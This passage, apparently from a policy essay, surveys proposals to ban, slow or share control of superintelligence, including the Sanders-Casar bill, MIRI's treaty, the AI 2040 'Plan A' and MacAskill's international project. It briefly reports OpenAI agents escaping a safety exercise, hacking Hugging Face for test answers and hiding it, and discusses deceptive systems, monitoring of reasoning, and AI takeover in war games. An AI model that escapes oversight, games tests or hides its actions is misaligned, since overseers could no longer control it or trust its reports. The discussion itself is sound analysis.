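Two American legislators, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have also proposed a ban. When they announced it on 3 September 2026, Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some reports, such as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, mistake the announcement for the introduction. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill,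 H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The announcement cited an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. More than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide what they were doing.

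The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The sponsors' September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. MIRI's halt is meant to end when someone can build superintelligence safely. The bill's ban has no such end, although a later Congress could repeal it.

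The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This provision could matter sooner than the ban on superintelligence itself, because OpenAI's agents have already tried to deceive people and a strict regulator might apply the rule to systems that companies are running now.

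The House bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. It generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit, and the department's head would revise the number every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release any that were not already public. Read literally, the bill would stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw. The pause could also last longer than its sponsors intend, because Congress could keep the department from being fully staffed by refusing to fund it or confirm its leaders.

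Companies would have to submit plans to the department for approval before developing an advanced system, and get approval again before releasing it. The department, with a board of scientific advisers, would monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It could order companies to disconnect a system from the internet or shut it down, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

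People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. A company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The obvious objection is that China would keep developing superintelligence. The bill tells the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would not depend on either. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six-month lead, a pause by the United States alone would mostly change which country built superintelligence first. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own appetite for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reason for binding rules at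 home, but it doesn't answer the objection about China. A pause might convince Beijing that Washington was serious, or lead it to speed up.

The bills are still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered them unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. An executive order by President Trump rules out mandatory licences for new models. Some employees of the leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, support the bill.

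The campaign group ControlAI drafted a British bill that defines superintelligence differently, and Alex Sobel MP introduced it in September 2026. Under the bill, a superintelligence is an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, circumvent or subvert the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A court would not have to compare the system with human intelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, calls on governments to act before another warning shot. A 2025 public statement had already called for a worldwide prohibition.

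### Who would be watched

OpenAI's founders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime. MIRI's draft treaty gives numbers specific enough to test this claim.

Members would have to declare any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, and keep those chips at sites open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule leaves out home computers. It would cover many companies and universities, and probably some hospitals. At full speed, each H100 does 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the training limit in:

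10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

Anyone who stayed under the chip limit would need a long time to exceed the training limit. But in about a week, the same chips could reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a project must be reported in advance.

That reporting rule would reach much further than the rule about chips. If H100s rent for $2 an hour and are kept half busy, a run of 10²² FLOP would cost around $11,000, which a small company or a university laboratory can afford. The developer would have to submit its training code and let the agency's staff examine all its data under supervision. If a hospital were training a model on patients' records, inspectors could see the records. The treaty requires logs of who has looked at the data and protection against copying, but the patients would have no say. A run could go ahead if the agency had not replied after 30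 days, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked.

Researchers would give up more, because officials would need to know what they were working on and perhaps what they were telling each other. Publishing an idea could be an offence even if its author never trained a model. Ordinary users would be affected indirectly, because their conversations with chatbots run on chips that inspectors would monitor.

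The treaty also allows countries to look for secret projects outside declared sites using "national technical means", which include satellites, cyber intelligence (hacking) and signals intelligence (intercepting communications). Governments already spy on one another in these ways, but a treaty that accepted these methods for verification would make it harder to object to them. It would also give a government an excuse to monitor anyone it could describe as a suspected AI developer.

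All this is global surveillance, but most of it applies to chip owners, developers and researchers rather than the general public. OpenAI's own plan for an inspection agency would also have tracked chips and electricity around the world. The ban adds a much lower threshold and control over research, so OpenAI's objection is strongest against those two additions.

The treaty needs the research ban partly to protect the privacy of people outside AI research. If better methods made it possible to build something dangerous with 10²² FLOP, a single H100 chip, which costs around $30,000, could perform that much computation in four months. A government that restricts a limited number of AI researchers now might avoid having to monitor millions of computer owners later.

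This only works if the research ban holds, and governments have a poor record of suppressing ideas. In 1979 the United States obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. A better training method would be harder to contain than a bomb design, because anybody with enough chips could try it without uranium or plutonium.

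### Bostrom's case for surveillance

The best-known argument that safety might justify watching everyone is Nick Bostrom's. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one mostly through luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials, but physicists did not know that in advance. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

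He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop people before they act, no authority can make countries cooperate, and motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

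If anyone could make a nuclear bomb, governments would have to catch people before they used one. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, under the deliberately ironic name "freedom tag". Software checks the recordings and alerts an officer when someone appears to be making a weapon. Bostrom does not recommend using the system, but he thinks it would be better than the alternative in some circumstances, and that it might be worth being able to switch it on quickly.

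The argument applies only partly to superintelligence in 2026. No one can build it at home, and the companies that might build it are easy to find. Bostrom treats separately the case of a technology that tempts a few powerful groups into disaster, such as a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first. Surveillance necklaces would not help much there, because the danger comes from governments and those they protect. The powerful groups would need an agreement they can enforce on one another, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues propose. Superintelligence would become more like the home-made bomb if building it took far less computing.

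Even then, the surveillance could keep a bad government in power, as Bostrom and his colleagues warned in 2020. Bostrom's argument also requires people to weigh a catastrophe that is only possible against a loss of freedom that is certain, and the people running the surveillance would gain the most from exaggerating the threat.

### Checking without looking

Bostrom suggests limiting the danger with "structured transparency", in which officials see only the facts they need and several independent parties must consent before the system can operate. Researchers have been designing similar methods for AI.

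Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what a company declares about its training. While the company trains a model, its chips regularly record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does but doesn't reveal the weights. The company also keeps a private record of the training. An inspector later picks stretches of the record at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats those calculations. If the results match the fingerprints, the company did the work it declared. The computer can report whether they match without showing the inspector the data.

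The inspector can test a random sample of the record instead of checking all of it. If a fraction f of the record is false and the inspector tests k stretches at random, the chance of missing the fraud is (1 − f)ᵏ. With 1% of the record false and 300 tests, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Chips can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so the test has to tolerate small differences without letting a cheat exploit that tolerance.

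Another approach is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A company could still run its existing models but could not practically train a very large new one, and inspectors would not need to see any conversations. The limit becomes less reliable as engineers learn to train models over slower connections.

In the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on the similar problem of verifying warhead material without exposing the design of a weapon. They developed "information barriers", which took the measurements inside a closed system and showed inspectors only a green or a red light. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement. Some use security features inside the chips or devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower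 programmes. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology still has to be built or properly tested, and that it needs safeguards against abuse.

These methods could protect chatbot users, patients and companies' trade secrets at declared sites. They would do much less for people suspected of running a secret project, or for researchers, whose interviews about their work cannot be reduced to a pass-or-fail result. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the current AI race creates more.

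### The other costs of a ban

Restricting research would also affect work that makes AI safer, because such work is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, came partly out of safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Under the book's treaty, the agency could permit safety evaluations that would otherwise break the limits, and members could pay into a fund for safety research. But scientists would need permission from officials with strong reasons to be cautious, and the list of forbidden subjects could grow quickly.

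The harm to people who are ill is potentially much larger. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence quickly led to medicine that prevented half of those deaths, a ten-year ban would result in 300 million preventable deaths. If the ban also cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, it would save 820 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today, on average, and would be well worth it. A 30-year ban with the same effect on the risk would result in 900 million preventable deaths, slightly more than the number of lives it saved. Scher and colleagues say that their halt might last for decades.

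Bostrom makes a more careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people already alive, he finds that it is often worth accepting even a high chance of catastrophe, and that the best time for a short pause is often near the end of development.

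The sum leaves out everyone who would be born if humanity survived, and many people consider the loss of all future generations the worst thing about extinction. It also assumes that the medical benefits would arrive promptly and reach everyone. About 5 million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Their families need money, clean water and clinics more than new discoveries, although faster economic growth could bring them those things too.

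A ban need not stop all medical progress. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so it would not have had to be reported. ESM3, a larger protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Its makers would have needed an exemption, which the book's treaty would allow for medical technology if two-thirds of the council agreed. Casar expects medical breakthroughs from AI and says that his bill would not pause every system. These exemptions would preserve specialised tools, but treating a disease that nobody understands might require the broader scientific ability that the ban is meant to prevent. Some biological models could also help people design weapons, so exemptions for medicine would need close supervision.

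A ban would only partly protect jobs. Scher and colleagues list mass unemployment among the problems that a halt would ease, and a ban probably would prevent the most extreme case, in which machines could do nearly every job. But companies could keep using the models they had before the ban, so the payroll clerk in Nairobi could still lose her job to one of them. Firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology, so layoffs might continue long after the last large training run. A ban would give her more time to retrain and her government more time to prepare, but neither the MIRI agreement nor the bill's published terms provide her with an income.

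The ban could also increase the profits of the companies that replaced her. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which both exceeded MIRI's training limit, but a few companies own the strongest models and keep them private. If nobody could legally train a better model, these companies would face less competition and could charge more. Economists call profit above what a firm needs to keep producing "economic rent". The ban alone would not tax this rent or require the companies to share their models, though governments could do either.

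## A slow, public build-up: the AI 2040 "Plan A"

A ban on superintelligence would have to last until somebody learns how to build it safely, which may take several presidencies. The AI Futures Project doubts that any agreement could hold for that long. In July 2026 it proposed a deal under which the United States and China would keep improving AI, slowly and in public, but delay superintelligence until about 2040. The group thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030.

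The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tells the story of this deal year by year, with more than a dozen supplements on how it would work. It follows *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race between companies ended in human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. The forecasters call the new scenario "Plan A" because they recommend it. They put the chance that governments will try something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group. If governments did try it, he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15%. He still recommends it because the alternatives look worse to him, though he has some sympathy for a complete shutdown.

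### Buying time

The main purpose of the deal is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then speed up the research further. In the scenario, the two governments reach their deal in 2029, when an intelligence explosion is about a year away. They agree on a limit to how capable any model may be and raise it together. By the mid-2030s, models match the best human experts in nearly every profession, and the limit stays there until researchers know how to make smarter systems safe.

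Both countries would enforce the ceiling by controlling chips. They would order manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers, and officials would trace older chips through sales records. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario. Each country's chips would go to data centres that the other country's inspectors could monitor. The monitoring equipment is not ready, but Alexander thinks engineers could finish it in one to two years. 80,000 Hours reports that the equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

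Kokotajlo wants the extra years because testing can't reveal every failure. A clever system with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer had to. Researchers would begin by having AI systems from different companies watch one another. They would then retrain the systems until they were reliably honest in ordinary conditions, and set vast numbers of them to work on making superintelligence safe. If that failed, the pause could continue. Kokotajlo says researchers at MIRI expect things to go wrong earlier, when officials approve a system that only seems honest.

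### Making the research public

Some data centres would train models and run experiments, while others would only run finished models for customers. Nearly everything researchers did in the training centres, including their code and methods, would become public almost at once. The weights, some of the training data and a few technical settings would stay secret, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards.

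To make model weights harder to steal, the plan would limit the public data leaving a training centre to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a model with a petabyte of weights (a million gigabytes) would take 32 years to leak, but a ten-terabyte model would take less than four months. The limit therefore protects smaller models much less, although outsiders could search the published data for signs of theft.

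The forecasters expect publication to weaken the race between companies. A company takes risks on a new method partly because its rivals won't have it. Many of today's models, for example, work through problems in written text, which people can check for signs of deception. A method that replaced the text with internal codes might be more efficient but harder to monitor. If rivals could copy the method immediately, a company would have less reason to develop it. Publication would also let scientists outside the regulated companies advise regulators.

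Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in methods, though in the scenario it keeps its lead in chips. Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession to China". Secret projects would benefit too. The forecasters guess that about two-thirds of progress in methods would leak, compared with about a seventh if researchers worked in sealed sites. They accept this because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects.

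### Spreading capability and keeping it reversible

Once companies stop racing and start publishing, others can catch up. In the scenario, dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier and sell similar products. Customers can use the models but cannot download the most advanced ones, because a terrorist with the weights could train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Slow progress creates a danger of its own, because both countries keep building data centres while the deal lasts. Kokotajlo imagines that superintelligence was a year away in 2029. By 2033 the extra computing power might let a country that broke the deal reach it in a month. The plan would therefore make data centres built after the deal easy for the other country to destroy.

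One way to let each country disable the other's chips is to design them to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. A cruder way is to build new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's buildings, and the staff would probably wreck the chips before troops reached them. The forecasters call this "mutually assured compute destruction". A country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, so it would be unlikely to do so over a trade dispute. If it did, it would not have to bomb a site outside Washington or Beijing.

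### Who controls a safe superintelligence?

The AI Futures Project also argues that a race would end badly even if a company solved every safety problem and its systems did exactly as they were told. Someone would still have to give the instructions. An intelligence explosion can turn a six-month lead into an enormous one, so for some months a few people, or one person, might command the only superintelligences in the world. Rivals would eventually catch up, which gives the leaders a reason to act before then. Their AI systems would offer them plans, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

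Rulers have always needed workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight, and both can refuse. A president or chief executive whose machines did the work of both would need far less consent. Subtler ways of gaining power, such as biased AI advice, might come sooner. Kokotajlo points to a recent experiment in which Claude was more likely to recommend a better-paid job over a more satisfying one when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The bias was small, and nobody has shown that it was deliberate, but a company could put a similar bias into millions of conversations before an election.

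Spreading capability solves part of this problem. If twenty companies in ten countries have similar systems, none can easily overpower the rest, and a voter who distrusts one chatbot can ask another. Published training records would also make it hard to hide an instruction to favour a president.

But twenty owners are still very few people. Kokotajlo accepts that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could form an oligarchy, and he doesn't think his measures alone are enough. In one of the project's war games, the AI systems were safe and obedient, and the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Publication lets citizens see an abuse of power, but they also need a way to stop it. With workers and soldiers replaced by machines, they would have to rely mostly on courts and elections.

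The deal also gives two governments control over the chips that all twenty companies depend on. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan on an online forum, argues that governments negotiating such a deal could always agree on a version without the protections for everyone else. Kokotajlo thinks power would be less concentrated under the plan than after a race, though perhaps more concentrated than it is today.

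### Growth, jobs and the dividend

The plan's economics depend on treating AI as a population. A system that matches a human expert is, in effect, an extra worker, and factories might double the number of such workers once or twice a year. Suppose for simplicity that output is proportional to the number of workers, human and artificial, and that the artificial ones double every year. Then:

growth over the next year = artificial workers ÷ all workers

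When artificial workers make up 1% of the total, the economy grows by 1%. When they make up 90%, it grows by 90%.

In the scenario, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. The Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* gives 50% for 2032 and notes that critics doubt both how quickly AI would automate research and how quickly businesses would adopt it. Governments in the scenario then hold growth to about one doubling a year by limiting chips and robots and selling the right to own them, because they fear what would happen if one country pulled away. Alexander notes that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years. In a footnote to the scenario, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s,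 or about 70% a year on average.

In Plan A, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The sale of permits pays for a "citizens' dividend", which Alexander, drawing on the supplement *Economics of Plan A*, puts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend grows 64-fold in those two years, while the cap lets the economy grow only about fourfold. Paying $1.6 million to each of 340 million Americans would cost $544 trillion, about 18 times US output in 2025. The payment rises with the supply of computing power, and the dollar figures include a huge adjustment for falling prices, so they are a poor guide to what people could buy. The weaker claim, that a government could afford to keep everyone comfortable, requires only a small part of this growth.

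Kokotajlo expects the social changes to be "very bewildering and scary" even if people are comfortable. The dividend gives people some economic power, but the government pays it and could stop.

Other countries would get less certain terms. Alexander describes them as observers without a real vote, who would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He calls this a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country could do much with AI on its own. The scenario's footnote also projects a 200-fold rise in the average person's wealth, but the average would be the same if a few countries kept nearly all the wealth.

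Some countries could bargain. Mongolia could ask to own part of the data centres it hosted, since it would have some physical power over them. Kenya might host none, and the published terms set no minimum share for its people, so the payroll clerk in Nairobi would depend on a foreign government's generosity. The two leading powers do have a selfish reason to share the gains. Kokotajlo thinks nuclear-armed countries that were left out, such as Russia, might go to war before their weapons became useless.

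### What stays private

Kokotajlo says that customers would keep their privacy even though research would be published, but the plan limits that privacy considerably. Inspectors must be able to check that a customer data centre is running only approved models. Companies would have to keep records when anyone used AI for dangerous work, such as building robots or studying engineered diseases. Some services could delete conversations immediately for ordinary uses, but only with models behind the frontier.

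According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would cap these fully private services at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Up to 100 million more chips could run services that keep records only some of the time, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. If countries built up to every cap, fully private use would run on about one chip in a million. Governments would also have physical taps on the data centres' cables, and people could not avoid the taps by running the best AI at home, because new advanced open-weight models would be banned. People would be asking these systems about their illnesses, businesses and political campaigns, and the critic compares the arrangement to giving a government access to every file on a person's computer.

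Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would be worse after a race, when fewer companies would control AI and the public would know less about them. He adds that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private use and without the ban on open models. This concession is useful because it means the strictest caps are not essential. But it leaves open who would stop Washington and Beijing from dropping the privacy rules later, since neither would have much reason to punish the other for spying on its own citizens.

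He also hopes that AI could reduce surveillance. A government program could examine data on a person's own device, answer one lawful question (such as whether the person is planning an attack), and then delete itself. The scenario also includes reliable lie detectors, which voters use on politicians. The forecasters admit that rulers might instead use them to find whistleblowers.

### Would the deal hold?

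Arms agreements often fail. Alexander cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026. The project estimates that Plan A would have about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening before 2040.

The threat to destroy chips, which is meant to limit the damage, may not be believable. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, points out that a country might refuse to wreck its own economy to punish a cheat. The cheat would then have years of extra chips and could do as it liked. Davidson would restrict new data centres and let companies improve their methods, because a country that broke the deal would then need years to build more of them. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version because governments can destroy chips but cannot make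 people forget a method, and because safer AI may need much more computing power. He accepts that other countries might let America go ahead if they thought it would probably be safe.

The forecasters also leave open how governments would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators approve, American ones object, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The critic asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* describes open research as the main mechanism for deciding the rules, but evidence cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Kokotajlo answers that even an unstructured deal would be better than the present situation, and invites better proposals.

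China may not want the deal. The critic puts America's lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries and robots. If China expected to win, it would have little reason to accept inspections. Kokotajlo agrees that this would weaken his argument, but he thinks America would then have more reason to want an agreement.

The project has run about 100 war games, and the ten or so that began with an agreement on something like Plan A went much better on average. In roughly two of those, though, players limited computing power without opening up the research. They learned little about safety, and the AIs took over after a new administration lifted the limits.

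### Secret projects

The plan assumes that a hidden project would have too few chips to win. In one branch of the scenario, China has a secret site with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, when the world has the equivalent of about 200 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. A secret site with 500,000 is therefore plausible, but not a worst case, since smuggling could continue until 2029.

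The estimate also makes it harder to believe that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips. If a third of China's chips are smuggled, inspectors who found every legal chip would still have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones, and the sales records for those would list the wrong buyers. Kokotajlo worries that even an honest Chinese government might not know where all the chips were. He thinks America should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

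Alexander says that a hidden project would probably need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, and the forecasters estimate a roughly 10% chance that one would reach even the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. Kokotajlo adds that if half a million chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the companies' much larger data centres could do it in months, so the open race should worry people more than a hidden project.

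### Delay and American judgement

Like a ban, Plan A would lead to deaths by delaying powerful medicine. In the scenario, expert-level AI comes about five years later than it otherwise would. If that AI could prevent half of all deaths, about 150 million people would die because of the delay. For people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by about two percentage points. Kokotajlo thinks the reduction would be far larger, because he thinks AI would more likely than not escape human control in a race.

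Alexander answers that Plan A is faster than most enthusiasts hope for. It includes a cure for cancer by 2035, while the models are still at human level. He also opposes very long delays, since nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come first. His answer and the growth figures rely on the same optimism about expert-level AI, so anyone who doubts the figures should expect more lives to be lost.

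The most obvious piece of luck in the scenario is that, as Astral Codex Ten says, America makes only good choices while other countries follow their interests. The forecasters defend this as a way of showing what to aim for. Alexander also hopes that accurate AI forecasters would help voters and politicians choose well, but in the scenario those tools arrive after America has made its most important choice. Kokotajlo cites the Trump administration's shift from opposing AI regulation to stopping the deployment of a Claude model over fears of misuse as evidence that governments can change quickly.

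He would now change the order of events so that the United States first regulates its own companies, for example by limiting research to 20% of their computing power, down from perhaps half today, and reserving the other 80% for customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. He expects Chinese companies to slow down too, because they copy so much American work, so acting alone would be less risky for the United States than critics of an American ban suppose. But this argument holds only while Chinese companies are behind, and one that caught up could keep advancing on its own.

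### Sabotage without a deal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would rely on the threat of sabotage without waiting for an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would hack the project or, at worst, bomb its data centres before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think sabotage is easy enough to deter any such bid.

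This could work between governments that refuse to sign anything, which makes it more realistic than Plan A in the short run. It is also more dangerous, because the targets would be on a rival's home territory. It would leave each government free to use AI against its own citizens, and it would provide no dividend for those who lost their jobs.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage has to come before the danger is complete, so rivals must know how far a secret project has progressed. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Plan A would be a large improvement because it would give both sides the research records, but they would still have to agree on what the records meant. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but a government deciding whether a new training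 method threatens it would have to rely on experts who disagree.

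## Shared ownership: an international AGI project and open global investment

Inspections, a ban or a slowdown would limit what companies build without changing who owns them. Two other proposals address ownership. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a group of democratic governments build AGI together and hold shares in the project. Nick Bostrom proposes leaving the work to companies and opening their shares to investors worldwide. Both want to prevent any one country from owning superintelligence, and both made concessions to the United States in the hope that it would agree.

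### The satellite consortium

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build one alone in the early 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose to work with partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and feared that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries.

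In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement on a shared satellite communications network. Each member put in capital and received satellite service, technical information and a return on its money. Votes depended on each country's expected use of the network, estimated from telephone traffic, so the United States began with 60.1%. Its share of the vote would shrink as others joined but could not fall below 50.5%.

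On fourteen kinds of important decisions, the Americans also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, launches and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

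Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

American officials had kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because they expected demands for one vote per country. Poorer countries still gained from Intelsat's network. The United States insisted on satellites that worked with cheap ground stations. Intelsat also had to charge the same prices everywhere, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor ones too. Rich countries eventually lost interest in supporting this arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

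### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill sets out his version, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes China will join later. Other countries and large companies could buy in.

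Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development at first. MacAskill accepts this because, when its systems became dangerous, a project with a long lead could stop for a few months without being overtaken.

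The treaty would divide the shares as follows:

- The United States would have 52%.
- The other eight founders would have 15% between them.
- All countries "in good standing" would share 10%. Half of this would go equally to each country and half in proportion to population.
- The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board. Companies would receive profits but no votes.

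Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, weighted by shares, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the aim as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

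If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. Only the other founders could then stop it, by withholding their agreement, yet the draft treaty mentions the two-thirds vote but not the founders' agreement.

The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and split the key so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. In case the United States refuses to give foreigners a switch, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a softer version in which each founder owns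 some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

Non-member countries could remain in good standing if they did not train large models without permission or attack members. They would receive their share of the 10%, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would decide which countries were in good standing, and non-members that were not would lose all AI-related trade.

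MacAskill thinks the project would be less likely than an American government project to end in a dictatorship and more likely to share its benefits, but more bureaucratic and less able to protect its secrets. It would reduce the racing that would continue among regulated private companies, but concentrate more power. A UN project would, in his view, be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he prefers his own because it is more feasible and makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. His preference is tentative, and he has become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will improve less explosively and that companies will make it safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

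The United States might join to share the costs, since the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. It also needs its partners' equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, which gives the Netherlands more bargaining power than any of the European countries had in 1964.

### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes no new international organisation. Companies would build AGI much as they do now, with five changes or additions:

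1. People and governments all over the world could buy shares. Rivals such as China would be welcome, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.
2. Laws, public pledges and the location of data centres would make it hard for any government to seize the company.
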